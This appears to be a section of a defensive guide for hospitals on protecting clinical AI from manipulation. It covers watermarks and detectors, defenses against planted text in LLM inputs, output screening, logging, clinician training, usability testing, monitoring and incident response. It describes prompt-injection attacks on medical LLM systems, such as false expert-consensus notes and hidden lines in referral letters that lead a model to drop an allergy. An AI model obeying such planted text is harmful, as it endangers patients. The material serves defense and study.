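A watermark hides information in an image's pixels as faint noise that software can find but people can't easily see. It is harder to remove than a signature, but hospitals have not adopted watermarks, and Eichelberg and colleagues explain why. Watermarks reduce image quality, so most proposals restrict them to the background, which software can't always identify. There was also no common standard, and an AI trained on a mixture of marked and unmarked scans might learn to recognize the watermark instead of the disease.

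Detectors look for signs that software generated an image. According to RSNA, the four LLMs in the *Radiology* study were 52% to 89% accurate on the chest X-rays from Stanford's generator, about as unreliable as they were on the ChatGPT images. If the best model were 89% accurate on both real and fake images, and one image in 10,000 were fake, it would raise about 1,200 false alarms for each fake it caught.

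A specialized detector might do much better. Before relying on one, a hospital should ask for results from an outside group that tested it on fakes from generators the detector's developers did not use. *Deepfake Media Forensics*, a review of the field, warns that detectors' error rates depend heavily on the method and the training data, whereas digital signatures are practically impossible to forge without the key.

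Detectors and origin records can be used together to check scans that arrive from elsewhere. *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence* (2026) proposes this for chest X-rays submitted to an image collection. One model checks an image's technical quality, another checks for signs that it is synthetic, and a registry records whether anybody has verified where it came from. An image that passes both model checks still counts as unverified until the registry shows that its origin has been verified. Hospitals could apply the same rule to discs that patients bring, since finding no sign of forgery in a scan doesn't establish which scanner it came from.

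### Keeping instructions apart from patient data

An LLM receives its instructions and the patient's documents as one stream of text. Developers try to separate the two by putting markers around the documents, warning the model not to follow any instructions in the documents, or repeating the task at the end. Lee and colleagues included more elaborate defenses in their benchmark, such as ranking the system's instructions above any retrieved text, or using a small LLM to remove commands from the user's question or from retrieved documents. All of these defenses depend on a model correctly recognizing which text is an instruction.

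*The Model Knows Better* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) compared several such defenses on medical exam questions. Part of the test used MDAgents, a research system in which several LLM agents can discuss a case before answering. The researchers ran the system on two models, added one false passage to each case, and counted how many correct answers changed to the wrong answer the attacker had chosen.

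| Defense | Attack success (Qwen / Llama) | Accuracy without an attack (Qwen / Llama) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% / 60.9% | 89.3% / 81.4% |
| Markers around the patient's data | 27.8% / 62.0% | 90.5% / 80.2% |
| Warning in the instructions | 18.7% / 61.1% | 90.5% / 78.8% |
| Model trained to ignore planted instructions | not tested / 54.7% | not tested / 61.9% |
| PromptArmor, which finds and removes planted text | 15.0% / 23.9% | 90.7% / 80.4% |
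| Sakib and colleagues' own defense | 3.7% / 7.4% | 89.0% / 81.2% |

Markers made no useful difference, and the specially trained model gained very little protection while losing almost 20 points of accuracy. One reason is that six of the eight types of attack contained no instruction to the model. In one example, a planted note claimed that experts agreed on reassurance for a newborn exposed to HIV, and the system stopped recommending a preventive drug. Even with the best existing defense against them, such notes succeeded in 31% of cases with Qwen and 44% with Llama. PromptArmor flagged none of the false texts from two other medical benchmarks, including Lee and colleagues'.

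### Limiting what a deceived model can read and do

Since some planted text will get through, the hospital should limit the damage it can do. A program that summarizes one patient's record doesn't need access to other patients' records or the open internet, or permission to order drugs. If a model drafts orders, the clinician should confirm each one on a screen that takes the drug and dose from the ordering system, not from the model's description.

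*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* recommends isolating retrieved content, checking its origin and controlling access to tools. It describes planted text as a more pressing risk than poisoned training data for many systems that retrieve documents. But limiting a model's permissions can't protect the content of a summary, because the model can leave out an allergy without any special permissions.

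For reference material, the hospital can restrict the model to a library of approved documents. Each document should have a named editor, a date and a stored fingerprint, which software can recompute to detect changes. DICOM (2026) describes this check for stored scans, but it works for any file. An approved library does not help with referral letters and patients' messages, which come from outside the hospital.

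### Checking the answer against something else

A hospital or supplier can also screen the model's output. One method checks answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as linked pairs, such as a drug and a disease it treats. Software breaks each answer into claims of the same form and flags any it can't find in the graph.

Alber and colleagues, whose experiment showed that a poisoned model can still pass the usual benchmarks, also built a screen based on such a graph. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that it caught 91.9% of harmful answers. Roughly one flag in five was false. The review reports that 81.3% of flags were correct, but its combined score for the two measures implies about 80%.

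That share would be much worse where harmful answers are rare. If half of the tested answers were harmful, the screen must have flagged about 23% of the harmless ones. At that rate, if only one answer in 100 were harmful, about 4% of the screen's flags would be correct, and staff would have to review 24 false alarms for each correct flag.

Checking an answer against a knowledge graph can't show that the answer has left something out, and it may flag a true claim that is too new to be in the graph. The check would also approve penicillin for a throat infection in a patient who is allergic to it, because the drug does treat the disease. The graph is also only as trustworthy as its sources. *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, by Yang, Xu and colleagues, investigates whether an attacker could corrupt graphs that developers build from published papers.

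Sakib and colleagues' defense uses the patient's own findings for comparison. After the system has given an answer, the defense works in four steps:

1. A small model labels each sentence of the record as an observation (a symptom, an examination result, a test result) or an interpretation (a diagnosis, a recommendation, an instruction).
2. A second model checks whether any interpretation supports the system's answer. If none does, the answer stands.
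3. If one does, the second model compares every interpretation with the observations alone, using its medical knowledge.
4. The software removes the interpretations that fail, and the system answers again.

When the system had followed the planted text, the defense's first step labeled the text correctly in 97% of records. The second step passed 96% of those records on for checking, and the third rejected the text in 87% of the records it checked. Together, the three steps detected about 81% of these cases. On records with no planted text, the defense intervened about 1% of the time and changed 0.2% of correct answers. It costs about $2 per 1,000 records.

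False alarms matter more when the record contains a useful expert opinion. On the exam questions, adding a true note raised the accuracy of MDAgents with Qwen from 89% to 98%, but only to 93% with the defense. On a harder set, a true note raised accuracy from 37% to 83% without the defense and to 52% with it. The checking model removes what it can't confirm, so among correct notes, a specialist's surprising diagnosis is most at risk.

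An attacker who could see the system's answers and rewrite the text up to five times still succeeded in 27% to 35% of cases. Harmful answers from MDAgents with Qwen fell only from 26.5% to 14.1% on the retrieved-document attacks in Lee and colleagues' benchmark. The researchers tested their defense on benchmark cases with openly available models, so its performance on long hospital records is unknown. They also state that it can't detect a changed finding.

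### Why a second reader may not help

A planted passage or an altered scan gives every reader the same reason to be wrong, so adding another model or a clinician may not protect against a deceived model.

Planted text can strongly affect MDAgents, a system that assigns some cases to a team of AI agents. When it ran on Llama and used a team, most of the team's agents agreed on a wrong answer in about one in five records without an attack and in almost two-thirds with planted text. Under attack, the wrong answer was nearly always the attacker's. The attack fooled the whole system more often (60.9%) than a single Llama model (52.2%).

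A clinician who reads the same letter or looks at the same altered scan can be misled too, as the radiologists in the *CT-GAN* experiment were. If somebody changes a patient's potassium in the record from a dangerous 6.8 to a normal 4.8, the model will report it as normal, and so will a second model and a doctor who checks the record. The laboratory's own copy would expose the change, and the patient's heart tracing might too.

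For the second check, different evidence therefore matters more than a different reader. Sakib and colleagues asked the same models that had followed the planted text to judge it separately against the patient's findings, and the models rejected it in 84% to 89% of records. But false notes claiming expert consensus succeeded in 33% to 40% of cases when the researchers left the planted text among the evidence, compared with 10% when they kept it out. A clinician who examines the patient, repeats the test or phones the letter's author provides a much stronger check than one who rereads the chart.

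### Logs that allow staff to reconstruct a result

If a doctor reports a strange summary three weeks later, the model, its instructions and the record may all have changed. Staff can find the cause only if the system saved:

- the exact version of the model and its settings
- the instructions, alert rules and thresholds in force
- the input, including every retrieved passage, as the model received it
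- the output, what the screen showed, and any edits by the clinician
- the time, and the account that requested the result

With such a log, staff can rerun the same version, removing one document at a time. If a missing allergy reappears when the referral letter is removed, the letter is the likely cause. They may need several runs, because LLMs usually choose words partly at random. The supplier also has to keep old versions available, and the hospital should require this in the contract.

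*On the Encapsulation of Medical Imaging AI Algorithms* (2025) notes that DICOM can already link an algorithm's output to its input, even across several steps of analysis. For reports, *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* (2026) proposes recording whether each item came from a model, a measurement or a radiologist, since these sources don't deserve equal weight. Neither method replaces a record of the instructions given to an LLM.

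A fingerprint of each document takes up less space than a copy and can prove that a file has changed, but it can't restore the original. The log should therefore keep a full copy of any document whose source might disappear. When staff correct a record, they should add a new version and keep the old one, as *Integrating medical imaging datasets with blockchain wallets* suggests for imaging reports.

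The log itself needs protection, because it contains patients' data and an intruder would want to erase evidence of the intrusion. Eichelberg and colleagues warn that log servers are attractive targets. People who can change the AI system should not be able to edit its log.

### Disclosing who pays and who can edit

A log can show that someone changed an alert on a certain day, but not that a drug company paid for the change, as happened at Practice Fusion. Before buying a system, a hospital should ask for a written list of everyone who can edit or who funds its instructions, rules and reference library. It should also ask for notice before each change, with the old and new wording, so that a pharmacist with no stake in the product can compare both with an independent guideline.

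Clinicians should be able to see this information too. A line such as "The maker of this drug paid for this alert" would give a doctor good reason to check the advice, but the doctor can't work out in a ten-minute visit how much the payment has biased it. It would be simpler for hospitals to refuse any clinical recommendation that a company with a product to sell has paid for or helped to write.

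## Training clinicians to read and question results

Even with a clear display and signed scans, someone has to read the status line, open the images and notice when a result doesn't fit the patient. Before training people, a hospital should decide what they must be able to do afterward, because a goal like "aware of the risks of AI" is almost impossible to test. The five goals below are testable, with examples for doctors who use stroke software.

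| After training, a user can | Example |
|---|---|
| State what each result and each blank means | Explains that a blank may mean "nothing suspected" or "not analyzed", and finds out which |
| Work out a predictive value for local patients | Says how many of the unit's next ten flags are likely to be right |
| Name the cases the system handles badly | Lists M2 branches, the back of the brain, badly timed dye and patient movement |
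| Catch a planted error | Rejects a flag on a sharp bend in an artery |
| Report a suspect result | Saves the scan and the result, and tells the right person during the shift |

Staff who produce the input also need to know how they affect the result. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with AI-assisted ultrasound. The software's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator, but chance could explain much of that range because there were so few patients.

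### Working out what a flag is worth

Clinicians often overestimate the chance of disease after a positive test, and presenting the numbers differently may help. Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025) compared two formats in *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, a randomized crossover trial in Germany. Each of the 167 medical students and 162 psychology students worked with both formats.

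Natural frequencies are counts of people. The other format uses odds and a likelihood ratio, which is the share of infected people who test positive divided by the share of uninfected people who do. In the trial's example, the ratio was 80% divided by 9.6%, or about 8.

| Step | Natural frequencies | Odds and likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 10 of 1,000 people are infected | 10 infected to 990 uninfected |
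| What the test does | It is positive in 8 of the 10 infected and 95 of the 990 uninfected | A positive result multiplies the odds by 8 |
| After one positive result | 8 of 103 are infected (8%) | 80 to 990 (7%) |
| After a second positive result | 6 of 15 are infected (40%) | 640 to 990 (39%) |

The small differences come from rounding. For the second test, the frequency format requires an extra step, taking 80% of the 8 infected people and 9.6% of the 95 uninfected ones. With odds, the student only has to multiply by 8 again.

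When given one positive test result, 36.2% of students answered correctly with natural frequencies and 21.6% with odds. When given two, only 4.9% answered correctly with frequencies and 10.6% with odds. Students also found frequencies easier to understand. Their most common mistake with frequencies and a single test was to give the sensitivity as the answer. With odds, they often got only the first number right, as in "80 to 920".

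It therefore makes sense to teach natural frequencies first, then odds for people who combine several results. But a better format is not enough on its own, since almost two-thirds of the medical students failed even the easiest version. Their course had not covered the subject before the trial, and because the trial only compared formats, it can't show how much a lesson would help.

A likelihood ratio is useful when the same software serves different groups of patients. Stroke software with the pooled sensitivity of 87% and specificity of 95% has a likelihood ratio of about 17, so a flag multiplies the odds of an occlusion by that amount. If 6.4% of patients have an occlusion, a flag raises the odds from 6.4:93.6 to about 111:94, a probability of 54%. If 17.8% do, the probability after a flag is 79%. Users should multiply again for a second test only if the two tests make unrelated errors,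 and the errors of the two Korean stroke programs were related.

### Warning people about AI errors

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested whether such a warning changes what people do. The first of their three experiments recruited university students, and the other two recruited online volunteers. None specifically recruited clinicians, and the disease, tissue samples and AI were all fictitious.

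Participants decided whether a sample was diseased by judging which of two cell colors was more common. The AI advised them on 60 samples and was wrong on ten, always on samples with the same mix of colors. Participants then judged another 25 samples without the AI. The table shows how often they misjudged the kind of sample that the AI got wrong.

| Experiment | What participants read | Errors with AI on | Errors after AI was switched off |
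|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| | No accuracy information | 29% | 19% |
| 2 (198 volunteers) | General warning | about 17% | about 14% |
| | No warning | about 30% | about 28% |
| 3 (243 volunteers) | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| | Warning, but no AI advice at any point | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute recommend emphasizing the error rate instead of the accuracy. The first experiment supports this only weakly, because the difference between the error-rate and accuracy groups was not statistically significant. The general warning worked well in the second experiment, but the same wording made almost no difference in the third while the AI was on.

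They also conclude from the third experiment that the warning protected people once the AI was off, since the warned group then did not differ significantly from the group that never had AI advice. But the warned group did not differ significantly from the unwarned group either, so the experiment does not establish whether the warning protected people.

In the first experiment, participants given no accuracy information followed the AI's wrong advice most often, even though their estimate of its error rate, 22%, was the closest to the true 17%. Knowing how often a system fails evidently doesn't tell people which result to doubt. A warning that named the troublesome color mix might have worked better, but nobody tested one. An equivalent warning for stroke software would be "often misses M2 blockages".

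Warnings should also be accurate. Vicente and Matute cite a study in which a warning about bias made people trust a fair model less.

### Spotting false images

Even after a warning, the radiologists in the *Radiology* study did not reliably spot AI-generated X-rays. Experience did not make them reliable either, presumably because reading genuine X-rays provides no practice with fakes. Senior staff therefore need this training as much as junior staff do.

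Healthcare in Europe's *Real or fake?* reports that the researchers have published a set of fake X-rays with quizzes for practice. It also lists clues that an image is fake, such as lungs that are too symmetrical, blood vessels in too regular a pattern, and fractures that break only one side of a bone. There appears to be no published test of whether the quizzes improve detection. Someone who learns the clues from one generator's images may miss another's fakes, and a quiz with many fakes could encourage false alarms on a ward where almost no images are fake.

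A few examples are enough to show staff that convincing fakes exist. Staff can spend the rest of the training on checks that don't depend on how an image looks, such as comparing it with an earlier scan, responding to a failed signature, and calling imaging IT.

### Practicing with planted errors

Several publications recommend training exercises in which the AI is deliberately wrong. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* suggests combining them with an independent first assessment, a structured search for contradictions, and a pause when the AI's output conflicts with the patient's condition. The recommendations are sensible, but the review doesn't report a trial of such training.

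In medicine, researchers have mostly used planted errors to test people, not to train them. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* describes a physical simulation in which doctors received safe and unsafe AI recommendations. The doctors stopped unsafe recommendations more often than safe ones, but not all of them. A colleague persuaded a minority of the doctors to follow an unsafe recommendation. The researchers suggest that a short briefing on the system's purpose and limits could have prevented this, but they have not yet tested the idea. It may also be worth training doctors and nurses together, since a doctor who catches an error still has to resist a colleague who hasn't.

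Much of the case for these exercises comes from research on AI use in general. Vicente and Matute cite experiments in which people who saw a system fail early were less likely to follow its later advice. Early failures can also make people too reluctant to use a system, so an exercise should include many correct results and track how often users reject them.

Trainers should tell clinicians explicitly which AI results were wrong and what they could have checked, because the physicians in experiments by Vinas and colleagues did not learn enough from patients' outcomes alone.

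Suitable cases may now be easier to produce. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* points out that LLMs can write realistic cases, which makes large simulations affordable. The study used text cases that reviewers had checked, so exercises with scans still need real images.

### Why 20 hours of general training was not enough

In the 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, physicians who received flawed advice scored 14 points lower despite 20 hours of AI training. One likely reason is that general advice to be critical doesn't show which of six recommendations is wrong. Sánchez points out that checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as making one, and these physicians had about 12 minutes per case. In the experiments on warnings, participants had shown in a practice round that they could classify the samples,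 but many then followed the AI's mistakes.

The trial can't show that the training was useless, because every participant had received it. If untrained physicians would have lost 25 points, rather than the 14 that trained physicians lost, the course prevented almost half of the harm. If they would also have lost 14, it had no effect, and if they would have lost only 8, it made matters worse, perhaps by making physicians overconfident. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign physicians to take the course or not, and then to receive sound or flawed advice.

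A general course may help a hospital meet the EU's AI literacy requirement, but it can't replace practice with the product its staff use.

### Whether skill fades with AI use

Clinicians can catch an AI's errors only if they remain good at the task themselves. The best-known evidence that they may lose this skill comes from polyp-detection software in colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centers who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the centers introduced the software, they used it on some days and not on others.

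The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

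There are several objections to reading this as a loss of skill:

- **Workload.** The centers performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second. Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who suggested that tired or hurried doctors might have found fewer adenomas.
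- **Different patients.** Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, so the centers took more patients from their waiting lists. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers it likely that differences between the groups remained after adjustment.
- **Missing data.** The researchers had no figures for how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect how many adenomas they find.
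- **Speed.** Osmani doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. They may only have changed their habits.

Another reason for doubt is that even on days with AI in the second period, doctors found adenomas in fewer patients (25.3%) than before its introduction. Budzyń and colleagues cite a trial in which the same software raised detection by about a fifth. At that rate, 25.3% with AI would correspond to about 21% without it, close to the 22.4% they observed without AI. So there may have been fewer adenomas to find, or less time to find them. However, doctors who had become less attentive could have missed more with the software on, too.

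The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed almost the same at about six per 100 examinations.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

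| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's performance changed significantly between the first and last phases. This doesn't contradict the Polish result, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. They may have relied on it during that period and recovered later. The Norwegian data are also compatible with a moderate loss, such as a fall from 28% to about 23% for the experienced doctors. The inexperienced doctors gained more than a year of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a decline.

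AI may help beginners learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later performed better, but this retrospective study included only six endoscopists.

It is reasonable to worry that clinicians who use AI will lose skill, but researchers haven't yet established that this happens. Budzyń and colleagues describe their own study as a source of hypotheses in their reply to a 2025 letter by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. The letter proposes regular practice with the AI off and separate audits of performance with and without it. Hospitals can do this with archived scans or simulated procedures, so that no patient goes without useful help.

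### A short course for one stroke unit

This course is for stroke unit doctors who act on the software's results. It takes just over three hours, in two sittings. Nobody has tested it, and the times and pass marks are judgments that a unit should adjust after a trial run.

| Part | Minutes | What doctors do | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings | 15 | Explain ten real screens, including a blank, a failed analysis and a failed signature | All ten |
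| Numbers | 20 | Use last year's local figures to work out how many flags were right and how many unflagged scans had a blockage | Both answers correct |
| Weak spots | 10 | Name the arteries and scan faults that the software handles badly | Everything on the unit's list |
| Practice | 45 | Judge 15 scans, see the AI result, decide again, then learn the truth | None |
| Test | 90 | Read 40 scans with the AI result in view, 12 of them with a wrong result | At least 10 of the 12 wrong results rejected and 25 of the 28 right ones accepted |
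| Reporting | 10 | Report one suspect result from the test | Scan and result saved, and the right person told |

In the practice part, the trainer records the doctor's first decision, the AI result and the doctor's final decision, as the thyroid review recommends. This record shows each doctor how often they gave up a correct answer and how often they corrected a mistake after seeing the AI result. In the test, doctors see the AI result from the start because that is how they work on the unit.

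The test has two pass marks because a doctor who rejected every result would catch all 12 errors. Half of the errors should be false flags and half missed blockages. Each error should be on a scan that most colleagues read correctly without AI, or the test will mainly measure how hard the scans are.

A test with 12 errors can separate weak users from strong ones reasonably well. If the pass mark is 10, a doctor who catches 60% of errors on average would have about an 8% chance of passing, compared with 89% for one who catches 90%. With six errors and a pass mark of five, the weaker doctor's chance would rise to 23%.

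Passing shows only that doctors can catch errors when they expect them.

Once a year, the doctors should read another 20 archived scans without AI. A change of one or two correct answers in one doctor's score means little, but a fall in scores across the unit would be a reason to schedule more practice without the software. When the supplier updates the product, the unit should revise its list of weak spots and repeat that part of the course.

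A doctor who fails the test can review the missed cases with a colleague and try again with 40 new scans. Until they pass, a second doctor should confirm any of their decisions that the software has influenced.

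## Testing before use, monitoring in use and responding to incidents

Before a product goes live, the hospital should watch typical users work with it in realistic conditions, because a doctor who has passed a training course can still misread a screen at three in the morning with two other patients waiting.

### A test with real users

FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) tells manufacturers how to run such a test, and hospitals can use the same method. The first step is to identify the critical tasks, in which a user's mistake could cause serious harm. Participants do these tasks on the final version of the product, as naturally as possible, with the dim light, competing alarms and interruptions they would have at work. They shouldn't think aloud, because they wouldn't do so on a ward. Their training should match what real users will get, and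 because people forget some of what they learn, the test should take place at least an hour after training, and sometimes days after.

In a test of stroke software, each doctor could work through 20 cases in about two hours, using a phone and a viewer, while a colleague keeps asking about other patients.

| Kind of result | Cases | Examples | Safe response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and straightforward | 12 | A flag on a real M1 blockage; no flag on a clear scan | Open the scan and act on what it shows |
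| Correct but easy to misread | 3 | No flag on a scan with an M2 blockage; a failed analysis | Keep looking for a blockage |
| Wrong | 3 | A flag on a sharp bend; a missed M1 blockage | Reject the result |
| Altered | 2 | A scan that somebody changed after signing; an alert that never reaches the phone | Find an unaltered source and report the problem |

With eight difficult cases out of 20, doctors will probably be more careful than on the ward.

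Testers have to keep the altered cases away from real patients. They should use invented patients on a copy of the system that has no connection to the live archive, the ordering system or real phones. They should also keep a list of every altered file and delete the files afterward. A planted instruction can be harmless, such as one to leave out an invented patient's allergy.

Each altered case also needs a clue that a doctor could find, such as an earlier scan, a warning in the viewer or symptoms that don't fit. A case without such a clue can only test the hospital's technical controls.

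### What to measure

**Comprehension.** A doctor may open every scan out of habit and still believe that a blank result rules out a blockage. The test won't reveal that belief, which could hurt a patient on a busier night when the doctor skips a scan. FDA therefore recommends asking about essential information directly, in open and neutral questions. "What does this screen tell you about the patient?" is better than "Does this mean that no artery is blocked?" The questions should come after the last case, or they will teach participants what to look for.

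Testers should count separately how many correct results and how many wrong results clinicians accept. Trust questionnaires are no substitute for these counts, although researchers usually use them. In the review by Strong and colleagues, 41 of the 57 studies that measured trust relied on participants' self-reports.

The FDA accepts time as a measure of success only for tasks where speed matters clinically and only if this is specified in the test plan in advance. In stroke care, the useful measure is the time between the notification and the doctor opening the full scan. For AI-drafted text, a very short review time can be a warning sign, since nobody can check a two-page summary in ten seconds.

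A doctor who rejects an altered result but tells nobody protects only one patient, so testers should record whether the doctor reported it, to whom, and whether the doctor saved the evidence.

FDA also asks testers to record close calls, in which a user makes a dangerous mistake but recovers in time. After the test, they should interview each participant about every error and close call to find the cause. If the screen caused a serious error, the manufacturer should change the screen and test it again. FDA doesn't accept a promise of extra training without evidence that the training works. In one of its hypothetical examples, a user ignores a real overheating warning after many false ones, and the first remedy listed is to reduce the false alarms.

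### What 15 users can show

FDA generally expects at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. Groups are distinct if they do different tasks with the product or are likely to use it differently. A radiographer who enters the side of the brain and a neurologist who reads the alert would belong to different groups.

The number comes partly from a 2003 experiment by Faulkner, in which 60 people tried out a piece of software. Samples of 15 found 97% of the known problems on average and never less than 90%. Some samples of five found only 55%. FDA warns that problems in other products may be harder to find, and says that the test is meant to find design flaws and their causes, not to measure how often users fail.

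Suppose that 15 doctors see a blank for a failed analysis and all of them understand it. If each doctor has the same chance *p* of misreading it, the chance that all 15 get it right is (1 − *p*)<sup>15</sup>. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/15</sup> = 0.181, or about 18%

So a perfect score is compatible with almost one doctor in five misreading the screen.

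| Users tested, with no failures | Failure rate that is still possible |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If the true failure rate were 10%, all 15 users would still pass in about one test in five. A single failure among the 15 would raise the upper limit to about 28%. Showing each of the 15 doctors four blanks isn't equivalent to testing 60 doctors, because a doctor who misunderstands the first will probably misunderstand the others.

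The test is therefore a good way to expose a bad screen, but it is poor at proving that a screen is safe. Few hospitals have 15 stroke neurologists, let alone 299. A smaller hospital can ask for the manufacturer's test report, share a test with other hospitals that use the same settings, and try its own wording on the staff it has. The rest of the evidence has to come from monitoring.

### Why an override rate is ambiguous

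Dashboards often show the override rate, which is how often clinicians reject the software's results, because it is easy to record. The table shows two invented hospitals that use the same product, which is wrong in 10% of cases at both.

| Per 1,000 results | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results overridden | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Right results overridden | 10 of 900 | 90 of 900 |
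| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong results accepted | 10 | 90 |

Doctors at Hospital A catch nearly all the errors, while those at Hospital B accept nearly all of them and also reject 90 good results. A change in the rejection rate is just as hard to interpret. If it falls from 10% to 4%, the product may have improved or the doctors may have stopped checking.

Auditors can tell the two hospitals apart only by finding out which results were right. If they checked 100 accepted results at each hospital, they would find about one wrong result at Hospital A and ten at Hospital B. The difference would be larger among 100 overridden results, with about ten right at Hospital A and 90 at Hospital B.

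### Four ways to monitor

| Method | What it shows | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of accepted and overridden results | How often clinicians accept errors and reject good results | Errors whose truth never becomes clear | Expert time |
| Sampled checks of drafted text | Faults that remain after the clinician has signed or sent the draft | Rare faults, unless the sample is very large | Reading the record behind each draft |
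| Planted errors in live work | Whether clinicians catch a known error on an ordinary day | Kinds of error that nobody thought to plant | Distraction from real patients |
| Incident reports | Problems that nobody expected | Every error that succeeded without being noticed | Little, if reporting is easy |

Audits give the best estimate for flags and scores. The auditor should judge each case before seeing the AI result, using later evidence such as a second scan when available. The sample should include cases the AI didn't flag, because a doctor who relies on a missing flag has also accepted a result, even though the software won't record it as a decision.

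Even a large sample of drafted text can miss a dangerous fault. If reviewers read 300 signed notes and find no serious error, up to 1% of notes could still contain one, or up to five a day in a hospital that produces 500 notes a day. A hospital can supplement the sample by having software compare the allergies and doses in every signed note with the allergy and medication lists, so that a pharmacist only has to check the mismatches. This won't help if the lists are wrong.

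Planted errors come closest to measuring what clinicians do when they don't expect a test, but they can also harm patients. A hospital that uses them needs strict safeguards:

- The error belongs to an invented patient, and nobody ever changes a real patient's result.
- The software blocks any order, transfer or message that follows from it.
- A named person on duty knows about the exercise and can stop it at any moment.
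- The software reveals the error as soon as the clinician has decided, and testers then confirm that they have removed it.
- Staff know that such exercises take place, and managers don't use the results for discipline.
- The hospital's patient safety committee approves the plan, and the exercise stops when the unit is busy.

Even with these safeguards, planted errors are a bad idea for stroke alerts, because a neurologist who rushes to an invented patient may keep a real one waiting. Planted errors make more sense in work that can wait an hour, such as discharge summaries or routine X-rays.

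Incident reports can't show how often incidents happen, because nobody knows how many went unreported. A rise in reports may only mean that staff have started to use the reporting form. But reports can reveal misreadings that no test included. The FDA based its warning about stroke software on information from real use.

None of the four methods would quickly reveal that somebody had changed an alert rule or a threshold, but the hospital can check for this by counting flags. If a unit scans 400 patients a month and the software normally flags 15% of them, or 60, chance alone would rarely take the monthly count below 39 or above 81 (three standard deviations either side). A month with 30 flags would be a good reason to check the settings that day, though the count wouldn't reveal a single suppressed alert.

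### Responding to a suspected manipulation

Most suspicious results will turn out to be ordinary errors rather than manipulation. Staff shouldn't wait to find out which they are dealing with, because the first steps are the same. For example, if a pharmacist finds that an LLM's summary has left out a patient's penicillin allergy and that the referral letter contains a hidden line of text, staff should respond before they know whether the hidden text caused the omission.

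1. **Protect the patient.** The doctor disregards the summary, stops any penicillin, and checks the allergy with the patient or a relative. For a suspect scan, the equivalent would be to examine the patient and repeat the scan if treatment depends on it.
2. **Stop using the output.** The person in charge switches off summaries for everyone, or at least those that include outside letters, and tells the wards to read the full records. The hospital must decide in advance who can do this at night. For stroke software, it also needs enough people to read the scans promptly without it.
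3. **Preserve the records.** IT staff copy the letter, the summary, the log and the settings before anyone restarts, updates or reinstalls the system. They block suspect accounts but don't delete them.
4. **Find other affected patients.** Staff search for the same hidden text, the same sender and the same account. The search should go back to the last date on which they know the system was sound, which may be long before the pharmacist noticed anything.
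5. **Re-read.** Clinicians who haven't seen the summaries go through the original records, starting with patients who could come to harm soonest. If 140 patients had letters from the same clinic and each record takes ten minutes, this is about 23 hours of work, so somebody has to free up the staff.
6. **Notify.** The hospital tells the affected patients and their doctors, the supplier, and any authority that the law requires. The supplier and the security team should hear about it on the first day, because other hospitals may have received the same text. Legal deadlines may also start as soon as staff become aware of the harm.
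7. **Restart on stated conditions.** Staff have found the route and closed it, the same letter no longer changes the summary, and clinicians have reviewed the affected patients. A named clinician and the head of security both sign, and auditors check a larger sample for the first month.

If nobody can find exactly how the manipulated text reached the AI summaries, the hospital could restart them without outside documents, but only if the evidence points to those documents as the source. Otherwise, the system should stay off. A yearly rehearsal that begins with a phone call at night would show whether anyone on duty knows how to switch it off.

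### Which duties are law

Some of the documents that hospitals and suppliers cite are binding and others are only advice.

| Document | Whom it concerns | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 4 (AI literacy) | Suppliers and hospitals | Law, already in application |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 (oversight, security) | Suppliers of high-risk AI | Law, from August 2, 2028 for medical devices |
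| EU AI Act, Article 26 (duties of users) | Hospitals that use high-risk AI | Law, from August 2, 2028 for medical devices |
| US device cybersecurity statute | Makers of connected devices that apply to the FDA | Law |
| US Medical Device Reporting rules | Manufacturers and hospitals | Law |
| US transparency rules for certified health-record software | Software developers | Law, repealed from December 28, 2026 |
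| FDA guidance on human factors and on decision support | Mainly manufacturers and developers | Advice |

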